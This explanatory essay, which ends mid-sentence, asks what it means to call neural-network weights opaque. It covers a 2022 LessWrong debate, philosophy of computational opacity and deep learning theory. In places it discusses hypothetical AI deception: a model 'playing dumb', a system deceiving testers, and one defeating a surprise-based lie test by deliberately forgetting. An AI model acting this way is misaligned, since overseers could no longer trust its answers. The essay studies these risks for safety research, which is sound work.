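# What it means to call neural network weights opaque, and whether theory can make them less so

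## What is the disagreement about?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training finds their values, so nobody sets them by hand. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights or more. In debates about AI safety, people often call these weights opaque, usually to warn that we can't check whether a system is honest if we can't see what it is doing inside.

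But people use "opaque" in more than one way. Some mean that science lacks a theory of why training produces networks that work. Others mean that nobody can examine a particular model and find out which claims it represents as true or what goals it has. In 2022, two users of LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk, encountered this difference while arguing over a single sentence. A few basic concepts make their argument easier to follow.

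### What is inside a neural network

*Learning theory for neural computation models* (Hsu, 2025) defines a neural network as a straight-line program, a list of instructions that a computer runs once from top to bottom. Each line sets a new variable to either a constant or the result of an operation on earlier variables or the program's inputs, and some of the variables serve as the output. The operations are differentiable, which roughly means that one can calculate how much a small change in an input changes the result, and training depends on this.

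The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular choice of function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4. The sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. Had the second weight been −2, the sum would have been −2 and the output 0. (Most neurons also add a constant of their own, which training adjusts too and which people usually count among the weights.)

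Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Hsu's simplest case is the two-layer network, whose output is a weighted sum of hidden units, the neurons that sit between input and output:

$$y = w_1 h_1(x) + w_2 h_2(x) + \dots + w_k h_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_i(x)$ is the output of the $i$-th hidden unit, and $w_i$ is the weight on that output. The weights of a whole layer form a matrix, a table with one row for each neuron, which is why matrices come up so often in arguments about neural networks.

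A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input, so a request for a recipe and a request for a sonnet use the same weights and produce different activations. In a language model, the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

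Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to pick good weights in advance, so they start with random ones and give the model the simple task of predicting the next word in any snippet from a huge body of text. A number called the loss measures how badly the model did. For next-word prediction, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30, and at 11% it falls to 2.21.

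Training is a search for weights that make the loss small. The crudest version would be what Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes as local search: begin with a random candidate, try small changes until one does better, and repeat. Gradient descent, the method that developers use for neural networks, replaces the blind tries with calculus. For every weight $w$ the computer works out the slope of the loss $L$, that is, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

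$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A toy network with one weight, $w$, outputs $w$ times its input. If the input is 3, the right answer is 6 and $w$ starts at 1, the network outputs 3. The squared-error loss is 9, and its slope is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight from 1 to 1.18, which raises the output to 3.54 and lowers the loss to about 6.05. After enough steps the weight settles at 2.

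Anyone who inspects this toy can see that it has learned to double its input. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Its developers could print out every one, but no person chose any of those values for a reason. As *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a review in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, points out, developers only need to design the training process. A single weight also has no meaning apart from the others. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all the weights that lead in and out of them, changes the table of numbers but not what the network computes.

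Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, distinguishes how a network is built from what it learns. People understand the matrices, gradient descent and the training objective because somebody had to write the code for each, but they understand only a few parts of what gradient descent has put into the matrices. If a user asks for a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the earlier words of the poem, a little randomness and the millions or billions of weights, which is more than anyone can hold in mind at once. Quanta Magazine compares researchers to a neuroscientist with a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. They can record everything, but the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

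### From "AGI ruin" to Geneva

People disagreed about how to describe this situation before the LessWrong exchange. Bayesian Investor's *Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) agreed that people point to an important truth when they call neural networks opaque, but objected that this truth is lost when they rephrase it as "black box" or as something impossible to find out even in principle. The blogger could not tell whether these people believed the stronger claim or had just worded theirs carelessly. A later forum post, *Recent progress in the theory of neural networks*, disputed the common view of networks as "matrix multiplications that nobody understands". It cited theorists' arguably complete understanding of how networks initialize and train in the limit where their layers become infinitely wide.

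In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with a broad ability to learn and solve problems, will kill everyone. Two of them concern opacity. In item 25 he writes that "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside" a network's giant matrices. He adds that graphs of where a layer of the network directs its attention do not help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" In item 33 he writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, both because "the matrices are opaque" and because whatever lies behind them is very likely so alien that it would not translate into human thought even if people could see it.

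Yudkowsky gives reasons to look inside a system rather than only watch how it behaves (items 17 and 31, again in the version on MIRI's site). A system that understands its own situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people testing it, including about how clever it is, so good behaviour could come from a well-meaning system or a scheming one. He also knows of no general way to put a particular inner property into a system, or to verify that it is there.

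The LessWrong user jem-mosig wrote the reply, *Deep neural networks are not opaque*. The user's comment page, *All of jem-mosig's Comments + Replies*, includes answers from the discussion and a later mention of "my post about the book". The book is *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, based on research with Boris Hanin. Since jem-mosig dates the book to the previous year, the post is from 2022, after Yudkowsky's list.

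The post disputes item 33, from which it quotes the phrase about opaque matrices, by comparing a network's weights to the molecules of a gas. A list of every molecule's position and speed would describe the gas but be useless for most purposes. Physicists use temperature, pressure and volume instead, and jem-mosig holds that nobody has fully understood a gas before deriving the law that connects the three. According to the post, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin found the quantities that correspond to temperature and pressure by studying a whole population of networks that start from different random weights. For jem-mosig, this was only a beginning. The post's author had not yet checked all the calculations, hoped that the theory might one day describe how a network's behaviour changes on unfamiliar inputs, and thought that such work would probably do more to make AI capable than to make it safe.

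The first commenter suspected that jem-mosig and Yudkowsky were using "opaque" differently, and could not see how the summary contradicted Yudkowsky at all. As an example, the commenter imagined GPT-3 falsely stating that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland (the federal government sits in Bern). If the weights are opaque in what the commenter took to be Yudkowsky's sense, we could not tell by looking at them whether GPT-3 was "just playing dumb" or really believed this, and nothing in the book as summarised seemed to help. The commenter did not expect that GPT-3 really holds the false belief, and would not have been surprised if somebody could work out the answer in this or similar cases, or find what had caused GPT-3 to play dumb. The commenter guessed that jem-mosig used "opaque" to mean that we have no idea why deep learning works, or no mathematical theory of training, and agreed that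 the summary disproves the claim in that sense.

jem-mosig partly conceded the point, answering, "Hmm, you may be right, sorry." The author had been treating opacity as one part of the problem of lie detection. On that view, theory comes first because detecting lies requires a mathematical definition of lying, and writing one requires understanding what goes on in a network well enough to have the right concepts.

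In the rest of the answer, which is preserved in full on jem-mosig's profile, jem-mosig attempts such a definition. After five minutes' thought and several dead ends, the best candidate was surprise, because a speaker who lies is not surprised when events contradict the lie. If an AI says that its operator will be alive tomorrow, and then shows no surprise at finding the operator dead, that is a bad sign. Information theory provides a way to measure surprise, which gives the idea some mathematical basis. But the tester must make the system believe that tomorrow has come, and must separate surprise at the death from surprise at the wording of the question. A clever system might even prepare for the test by deliberately forgetting that this wording was possible. jem-mosig thought that a theory of how networks form their internal representations could help with the wording, but still called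 the whole idea a probable dead end because the tester has to make the system believe something. ADifferentAnonymous replied that separating the two kinds of surprise would count as "substantial progress on the opaqueness problem". jem-mosig answered that the idea was worth exploring, but was not strongly confident in it.

The first commenter's reading of Yudkowsky is better supported than jem-mosig's. The phrase jem-mosig quoted comes from a sentence about what GPT-3 is thinking, and item 25 uses a question about a system's plans as its test. The misreading is understandable, since "no idea what's actually going on inside" could also be a complaint about missing theory. A later part of the discussion also favours the commenter. When a reader asked what the theory could predict, jem-mosig's examples were about how to set learning rates from layer to layer and how deep a network should be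 for its width. These are useful for building a network, but they don't concern what a finished network represents as true.

### Why one question can be open when the other is closed

A network is opaque in the theory sense if we have no general account of why training produces networks that work, and in the belief sense if we cannot tell what it takes to be true or is trying to do. One can consistently say that the 2021 book, or some successor to it, has dealt with the first problem but made no progress on the second.

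Developers could train two networks of the same design, one on accurate text and the other on text with every "Bern" changed to "Geneva". The same theory of training would cover both, and given the text, it might even predict that the second network will name Geneva as the Swiss capital. But in the commenter's example we already have the answer. We want to know why the network gave it, because a third network, trained to give wrong answers about capitals on purpose, could produce the same word.

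People can also find a reliable method before they have a theory that explains it. They measured temperature for about two centuries before physicists could explain heat as the motion of molecules. Researchers might similarly find, by trial and error, a reliable way to tell when a model contradicts what it knows, without having a theory of why training works. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought researchers could already do something like this for simple facts, by locating a fact in the weights and telling whether the model knows it or is parroting it. Whether that is right depends on how researchers could test the Geneva question, which takes experiments to settle.

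After the concession, jem-mosig's remaining claim is that nobody will build a trustworthy lie detector without first having a theory of what a lie inside a network would be. The thermometer counts somewhat against this, since the instrument came before the theory. But a thermometer doesn't have to deal with deception, and a method found by trial and error on honest models might fail on exactly the model that has a reason to hide something. So the theorists' work could matter a good deal for the belief sense without solving it. Some theorists describe their aims in similarly modest terms. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, a 2026 interview, Jamie Simon describes the mathematical theory he and his colleagues hope to build as a physics of deep learning, "more distant from the semantics" than research that tries to say how models think.

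The belief sense has the most immediate consequences for safety. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody could catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts. That left theoretical arguments that training might produce such thoughts. Some people found these arguments thoroughly compelling and others found them laughable. Amodei sympathised with both camps and suspected that the lack of evidence was part of why the debate had become so polarised. A better theory of learning rates would not have supplied that evidence.

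The word also has a third sense, which concerns mechanism. A writer in Communications of the ACM rejects "black box" and calls deep learning a number-crunching "white box", arguing that we know exactly how it works and merely fail to fit its results into our familiar concepts. That is true of the arithmetic, but someone who can follow every multiplication in a network may still not know which computation the multiplications add up to.

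## What different things can "opaque" mean?

Philosophers of science began to argue about opacity because of computer simulations. A climate simulation might predict that the sea will rise by 0.44 metres, but the scientists who ran it could not retrace the calculations by hand. Much of the debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given what kind of creature the person is.

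Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this definition leaves its important words unclear. If the "elements" are large, such as the state of the simulated climate in each year, there are few enough for scientists to look at each one in the output, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a simulation opaque when nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart finds this too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

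People can understand how a computation works even when it is too long to check by hand. The proof of the four-colour theorem is a famous example. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a computer that spent over a month going through 1,834 graphs, and nobody has ever checked the whole proof without a computer. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that Appel and Haken still knew exactly what their program was doing, because it did what they would have done, only faster. They then imagine a neural network that has learned to judge such graphs from examples, has never made a mistake, and approves all 1,834 in about a minute. Nobody could check this result by hand either, and nobody would know what method the network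 had used.

### Transparent to whom, and at what level?

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional (or algorithmic) transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data involved.

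Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists who implemented the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not known about. They knew the algorithm but not everything that the code was doing. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, which astronomers could not detect by reading the code. Conversely, people wrote every line of the big climate models, but over the years they added many local fixes that work but have no principled justification. With enough of these fixes, it becomes hard to say what the algorithm is.

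A trained neural network mainly lacks functional transparency. Creel grants that someone with the weights and an image could, at least for a smaller network, trace every neuron's response and predict how the network will classify the image. That person still would not know why the network classifies images correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel and Gyges both distinguish the algorithm that guides the learning from the one the network learns, and Duede and Davey place all the opacity in the learned algorithm.

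*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) draws the same contrast more sharply. It describes a deep network as mathematically "fully transparent", since anyone with access can inspect every weight and a computer can carry out every step. But people generally can't interpret the resulting formula in terms of what the network is about. A simple formula for house prices might add a fixed sum for each square metre and subtract another for each year of age, and both numbers mean something to a buyer. A large network's weights don't come with such an interpretation.

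### What makes a network hard to follow?

People disagree about what makes a network opaque, even though many of them think the cause is obvious. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) survey the philosophical literature and note that there is still some debate about which features of a deep network are enough to make it opaque. Anders Søgaard, who made the most systematic attempt at an answer in 2023, first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights came out of its training data. The distinction resembles two ways a doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient has the same symptoms as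 earlier patients who had cancer.

Søgaard then tests five properties of deep networks. For each one, he takes a model that everyone can follow, adds the property, and asks whether people can still follow it. His starting points include a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weighs the evidence from each input feature separately.

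**Size** alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. If a film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, we can explain a Naive Bayes model's verdict by saying that the four outweighed the two. With thousands of words on each side, nobody can hold the explanation in mind, and the same is true of a decision tree with a million nested questions. But size alone doesn't make a model training-opaque, because every number in a Naive Bayes model, however large the model, is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

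The continuous quantities in neural networks cause neither kind of opacity, although people are often thought to reason better about discrete ones. Naive Bayes also uses continuous probabilities, and a rule such as "taller than six feet and older than fifteen" is easy to understand even though height and age are continuous.

**Nonlinearity.** In a linear model, each input adds or subtracts in proportion to its size. Networks contain steps that break this rule, as does an income tax with a threshold. Suppose one step turns any $x$ above 30 into $3x + 4$, the next turns any result above 15 into four times itself plus 3, and both leave other numbers unchanged. The output is $x$ for inputs up to 15, $4x + 3$ from there to 30, and $12x + 19$ above 30. This takes a minute to work out, but it is no harder to follow than a small decision tree.

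**Instrumentality** is Søgaard's word for a network's reliance on internal quantities that nobody has given a meaning. He argues that scientists constantly combine several variables into one, as when they use mass in place of volume times density, and that a few such combinations don't make a model unreadable. If a combination involves too many variables to understand, he attributes the problem to size.

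**Incrementality.** Networks learn from small batches of data in a particular order, and a different order can give different weights. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque, because each weight results from perhaps millions of small changes made in an order nobody recorded. Some incremental methods are exempt because they provably produce the same model whatever the order. But incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. Training begins with random weights, so it is possible, though extremely unlikely, to draw exactly the finished network at the start, and this untrained copy would be just as easy or hard to follow as the trained one.

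Søgaard boldly hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. An obvious objection is that he tests one property at a time, when the opacity of deep networks might come from a combination of properties. He replies that some other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental, and people usually consider some of them transparent. He also says he has found no small model that is inference-opaque.

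This defends the hypothesis about small models fairly well, but it doesn't show that size is all that matters among large ones. Someone can pick out one number in a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters and learn that it measures how strongly "dreadful" counts against a film, but we can usually learn nothing from one number in a neural network of the same size. John Zerilli, whose terms Duede borrows, would call the Naive Bayes model intelligible but not fathomable, meaning that people can in principle work out how each part relates to the others but can't take in the whole. Søgaard rejects this distinction because Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, and some nonlinear rules are very simple, such as one that outputs "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. That example is a reason not to use linearity as the criterion, but a large system whose parts have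 readable meanings still differs from one whose parts do not.

If size is the main problem, the remedy is a shorter description, but shorter descriptions leave things out. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary must omit more than a full-page one. Researchers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left. What a summary omits might be what matters for safety, since a description that captures 99% of a model's behaviour could easily miss a rare deception.

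### Three senses and a fourth possibility

The first two senses of "opaque" are similar to some of these definitions. The theory sense is more general than Søgaard's training-opacity. An epidemiologist can explain why a disease spreads without knowing who infected whom, and a theorist might explain why training succeeds without knowing which document set which weight. The mechanism sense is about which computation a particular trained network carries out, so it is close to Søgaard's inference-opacity and to what Creel would call a lack of functional transparency.

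The belief sense has no exact counterpart in the philosophical literature, perhaps because philosophers took the concept of opacity from work on simulations such as climate models, which nobody suspects of believing something other than what they report. The closest concept is Florian Boge's what-opacity, which, as Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, concerns what a network learns rather than how it learns. But someone could know a good deal about what a model has learned without knowing what it believes. For instance, they could know that it stores both "Bern" and "Geneva" in connection with Switzerland, but not which of them it takes to be the capital.

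A fourth possibility is that some of a model's concepts have no human translation. The table shows what each kind of opacity would mean for the Geneva example, where we want to know whether GPT-3 is mistaken or playing dumb.

| Sense | What is unknown | What knowledge would remove it | Would that settle the Geneva case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why training produces networks that work | A general account of how training shapes networks | No. The same account could cover a mistaken network and a deceptive one. |
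| Mechanism | Which computation this trained network carries out | A faithful description of the computation that people can follow | Probably, if it covers the steps that lead to "Geneva" and we know which of them amount to a belief |
| Belief | What this network takes to be true, or is trying to do | A way to tell sincere answers from insincere ones that works even if the network hides the difference | Yes, since this is the question |
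| No human translation | What the network's concepts are about, where people have no matching ones | New concepts that people can learn, or evidence that existing ones are close enough | Probably not needed, since "capital" and "Switzerland" are human concepts |

Knowledge in one row need not bring knowledge in another. Creel describes genetic programming, in which a computer generates many small programs, keeps those that do best at a task, swaps and mutates their parts, and repeats. It is fairly clear why this tends to produce better programs, but the winner may be so long and unintuitive that nobody can say how it works. People then understand the process while the mechanism remains opaque. Someone can also understand a mechanism without understanding the process that produced it. A person who has never heard of gradient descent can read the one-weight network that doubles its input, and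 the network would be just as readable if someone had picked the 2 at random.

Researchers can also know how a model produces an answer without knowing what it believes or intends. Suppose they find that one part of a model retrieves "Bern" when somebody asks for the Swiss capital, and that another part replaces it with "Geneva" when the request seems to come from a quiz for beginners. They would know every step and might still disagree about whether the model is lying, playing the role of a bad student, or doing what it thinks the user wants. To settle that, they would need to define what counts as a belief or an intention in a network, which they can't do by tracing the steps.

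In the opposite case, we know the belief but not the mechanism, as is often true with other people. Søgaard gives the example of a doctor, Mary, who has seen sleep apnea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and noticed her looking at them. Mary clearly believes that Eric has sleep apnea, but neither of them can be sure whether his eyebrows influenced her diagnosis, since people are often wrong about their own reasons.

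A similar shortcut might work for AI. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque machine learning methods to make images of black holes, as long as other methods provide independent checks on the results. So researchers might come to trust a test for what a model believes before they understand how the model works. But they would need independent checks too. Astronomers have other ways to reconstruct an image from the same telescopes' data. If a capable model had a reason to hide a belief, it's much less clear what could provide an independent check, since the model's answers would be the first thing to become unreliable.

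### Could a concept have no human translation?

Yudkowsky guessed that a model's thoughts would be too alien to translate. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds a similar worry in the later work of the philosopher Humphreys, who holds that machines may represent the world in ways people cannot understand. People build the hardware and choose the architecture, but in Humphreys's words "the details of the internal representations are constructed by the computer, not by humans". Scientists can judge these representations by their own standards as long as they can translate them into the terms of their field. Humphreys thinks deep networks sometimes prevent this translation, partly because their representations are implicit and spread over many parts of the network.

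Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps choose the features, such as the thickness of the cortex, that a program extracts from brain scans. Newer systems construct their own features by sliding a small grid of learned numbers over the image and adding up the weighted pixels. These features may predict illness well, but it's hard to tell whether they reflect anything that psychiatrists recognise.

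Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other important parts of a machine learning system. That is a fair reply about science as a whole, but it helps less with the belief sense of "opaque", because controlling everything around a particular model doesn't show what that model represents.

"No human translation" can mean several things, some more serious than others. Sometimes people only lack a word. Before physicists named momentum, nobody had a word for what a machine tracking mass times velocity was tracking, but they could have explained it in a sentence. A network may have many such features, and some that seem strange may turn out to be ordinary. Ratti mentions networks that might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally left in the image. Such a network's criterion would look inexplicable until somebody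 noticed the stray information, and then it would be easy to understand.

In other cases the translation exists but is too long for anyone to hold in mind. A feature might combine ten thousand considerations, each of which makes sense by itself. People could translate any part of it or roughly summarize the whole. This is Søgaard's problem of size again, within a single concept. It would be a serious obstacle, though better summaries would still be progress.

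The strongest claim is that a network could contain a concept people couldn't understand no matter how much time and paper they had. Such a concept would still have a complete description, because everything inside a network is a function of its inputs and the weights completely specify that function. But people might not understand the concept even with that description, just as a person can verify every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true.

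Direct evidence for this strongest claim is hard to imagine, because anyone who could explain an example of an untranslatable concept would have translated it. Researchers could report only that they tried for a long time and failed. But they would also fail if the translation were merely very long, or if their methods were poor. So current failures to interpret parts of a network are weak evidence that those parts are alien.

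There is also some reason to expect language models to share our concepts. They learn from text that people wrote, and it would be difficult to predict what people write about Switzerland without representing something close to our concept of it, though the two might not match exactly. There is less reason to expect this overlap in a system that learns mostly from success at tasks, where nothing requires its concepts to resemble those in human writing.

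In the Geneva case, "believes" is the word most likely to cause trouble. A model might represent only what tends to appear in different kinds of text, with no separate record of what is true. "Bern" would then be the right continuation in an encyclopedia, and "Geneva" in a story about a confused tourist. Neither would be the correct answer to which one the model really believes, because the question assumes a distinction that the model doesn't make. The translation would fail even though every concept about Switzerland had been translated correctly.

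### Would another kind of AI be less opaque?

On LessWrong, people often call today's models "giant inscrutable matrices". The phrase seems to imply that the matrices are the problem and that developers should build AI out of something more readable. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the forum user 1a3orn argues that there is probably no better alternative.

Every generally intelligent thing we know of, including the brain, consists of enormous numbers of simple connected units, 1a3orn argues, and networks of such units took only a few years to surpass decades of work on hand-built systems for translation and image recognition. 1a3orn admits this doesn't prove that intelligence must work this way. But if intelligence does work this way, matrices are about the most convenient form it could take. Anyone with the file can copy a network and read any weight in it, and the computation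 proceeds in orderly steps. A more brain-like machine, whose neurons fire at separate times, would be much harder to follow. If the connections were physical parts of an analog device, just reading one of them might take a huge effort.

1a3orn then argues that the models are hard to understand because of what they learn. A model that predicts the whole of human writing needs representations of nearly everything that people write about, so any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to understand at first, whatever its design. Finally, 1a3orn says that inscrutability is a fact about the observer. An astronomer in 1600 might have complained about the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars and proposed looking for an alternative to Tycho Brahe's long tables, but Kepler needed those tables to find his laws.

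The claim about what models learn fits Søgaard's analysis, since anything that stores so much must be large, and size is enough for inference-opacity. But the claim is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, and it gives no reason to think they would all be equally hard to read.

The claim about the observer is correct on Humphreys's definition, which makes opacity a relation between a process and a person at a time. But opacity can be relative to an observer and still be permanent, as essential opacity is. The two claims are also in tension. Kepler could replace the tables with three short laws because planets move simply. If language models are difficult because the world they describe is complicated, there may be no short laws behind most of their weights. One later reader of the post was more hopeful, and saw support for it in Anthropic's work on finding readable features inside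 Claude 3 Sonnet. 1a3orn acknowledges that the argument could be very bad news, since matrices are no easier to interpret just because there are no alternatives to them.

The year before, John Wentworth had criticized the alternatives on different grounds in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth says the diagram is easy to read largely because of its labels, which the mathematics never uses. The same diagram could be relabeled to describe how the season affects somebody's sleep, and with random strings for labels it looks about as mysterious as a neural network. He thinks interpretability is entirely a matter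 of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that a node called "tree" is no easier to check than an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. He suggests that we might be lucky that deep learning is winning, because its lack of labels at least makes our ignorance obvious.

A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, replied that the post was idle speculation and that existing alternatives refuted it. The examples included work that approximates neural networks with decision trees, where any decision can be traced back through the branches, and a system of synthesised programs that had matched the best character-by-character language models of its day. Another commenter doubted that tracing decisions would help at scale, because people could trace single decisions in a tree that imitated GPT-3 but still couldn't predict what it would do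 in new circumstances without running it. The researcher did not know whether these methods could match the leading models of the time, but thought that being able to trace decisions at all was an improvement on neural networks. The researcher also thought that the complaint about scale would apply to any large piece of software.

Wentworth accepted the comparison with software, answering that large programs written by people are also uninterpretable and that many ordinary bugs occur because a variable no longer represents what it is named for. But he added that the problem is much more severe when a machine generates a system of the same size. The reply was that he had given up the claim in his title, since nobody had called the alternatives perfectly readable. The discussion then turned to whether this comparison is fair. People can't write by hand a model that does what the large networks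 do, so any rival would also have to learn its structure from data, with nobody to label the parts.

Another participant noticed that the two sides were talking about different things. The program-synthesis researcher wanted to know how a system's parts combine to produce an output, and decision trees do better on that question. Wentworth wanted to know whether the labels on those parts are accurate, and the systems are more alike in that respect. In this reference's terms, the researcher was mostly asking about mechanism. Wentworth's question is closer to the belief sense, because we can't tell what a system takes to be true without knowing what its parts represent. If a database contains the entry "capital of Switzerland: Geneva", for example, we can't tell from the label whether the rest of the program treats it as a fact, a common mistake to correct, or an answer to give to certain people.

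The same difference came up in a discussion of a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. One commenter considered it interpretable because anybody can see in advance that it will fail in winter. Someone replied that it isn't, because it doesn't really detect trees and people who think it does will get into trouble. The first commenter could predict the failure from the code, which is more than most people can do with a trained network, but the label "tree detector" was still wrong.

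Some objections to Wentworth don't depend on labels. One reviewer of the post imagined a task that takes five unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a neural network, which makes the network clearly less readable. If the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model would technically be more interpretable, but nobody could read either. Another commenter pointed out that in a system built on a probabilistic diagram, we at least already know the procedure by which it draws conclusions. Researchers would consider it huge progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out such a procedure.

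These objections refute the title of Wentworth's post but not its main point. Knowing the procedure and being able to trace its steps probably does make a system less opaque in the mechanism sense. It is unknown how much of this advantage would remain in a system as capable as today's language models, and nobody in the discussion could name a symbolic system of that size for comparison. The advantage is smaller in the belief sense, because somebody would still have to check what the parts represent.

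As a compromise, developers could also push a neural network towards a more readable form during training. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, another post from the same community, argues that a light push towards sparse connections or symbolic programs leaves the network about as messy as before, while a strong one cripples it. The post estimates that useful levels of sparsity require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same training. It allows that somebody might find a setting in between that makes a network usefully clearer without ruining it.

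That drawback matters less to someone who thinks opaque systems are too dangerous to build at all. In a 2025 discussion of whether inscrutability had always been inevitable, one participant argued that rule-based systems had been falling behind since the 1990s and were never likely to work. The questioner accepted this explanation but disputed the word "inevitable", arguing that if matrices will probably kill everyone and logic probably won't, people should agree to use logic even though it works worse. The first participant replied that rule-based systems would probably not work even with decades of effort, and preferred a permanent worldwide halt.

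## What does the theory of deep learning explain so far?

jem-mosig cited *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) as evidence that neural networks are not opaque in the theory sense. Roberts and Yaida grant that nobody needs a theory to know how a network computes its output, since the instructions can all be read. They want to explain why a trained network computes one function and not another. Their precedent is the steam engine, which people at first improved almost by chance, before physicists worked out the theory behind it. Their approach, like jem-mosig's comparison with a gas, relies on the fact that a system with a huge number of parts can be easier to describe than one with a few.

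### From infinite width to finite width

Roberts and Yaida ask how outputs are distributed across an ensemble, their term for the population of networks that could result from different random starting weights.

A direct calculation is intractable. A trained network's output equals its output before training plus corrections for how far the weights have moved, and this sum (a Taylor series) generally has infinitely many terms. It includes the slope of the output with respect to every weight, the rates at which those slopes change, and so on. Every term is random because the starting weights are random, and the final weights depend on the data, the learning rate and every other detail of training.

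All of this becomes simple if every layer has infinitely many neurons. The series then stops after the slopes. A neuron in a deep layer adds up so many small random contributions that the total follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, as the average of many dice rolls does. Training also has an exact solution, which is the same whether training reaches it in many small steps or in one calculated step.

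Roberts and Yaida calculate the statistics of a deep network one layer at a time. The sums in the first layer are exactly Gaussian because the starting weights are. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so the same rule gives its statistics from those of the layer before. Because the rule repeats, small changes in a signal's size compound. If each layer multiplied the typical size of a signal by 1.1, 50 layers would multiply it by 117, while a factor of 0.9 would leave only 0.5% of it. The slopes that gradient descent needs can grow or shrink in the same way, which practitioners call exploding and vanishing gradients. Roberts and Yaida derive how large the random starting weights should be for the factor to equal 1, a condition they call criticality. They argue that this makes some popular fixes unnecessary, such as cutting the slopes down whenever they get too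 big.

But infinitely wide networks, as the book sets them up, are a poor model of real ones. In practice the choice of training algorithm affects the result, and at infinite width it doesn't. Worse, the activations in the hidden layers stay as they were before training, so the network never learns a useful way to represent its inputs. Roberts and Yaida therefore add a correction for finite width:

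$$p(f^{*}) = p_0(f^{*}) + \frac{p_1(f^{*})}{n} + \dots$$

Here $f^{*}$ is the function that a trained network computes, $p$ is its probability distribution over the ensemble, $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, and $p_0$ is that distribution at infinite width. Physicists use the same method for weakly interacting particles, solving the problem without the interaction and then adding its effects in order of size. The book computes the $1/n$ term and drops the smaller ones. This requires four terms of the Taylor series instead of the two needed at infinite width, and the resulting distribution is nearly Gaussian.

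### The neural tangent kernel

When a network takes a training step on one example, its outputs on other inputs change too. How much they change depends on how far the inputs rely on the same weights. The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues identified in 2018, measures this. For each weight $\theta_i$, take the slope of the output on one input, $x$, and multiply it by the slope of the output on another input, $x'$. Then add up the products over all the weights:

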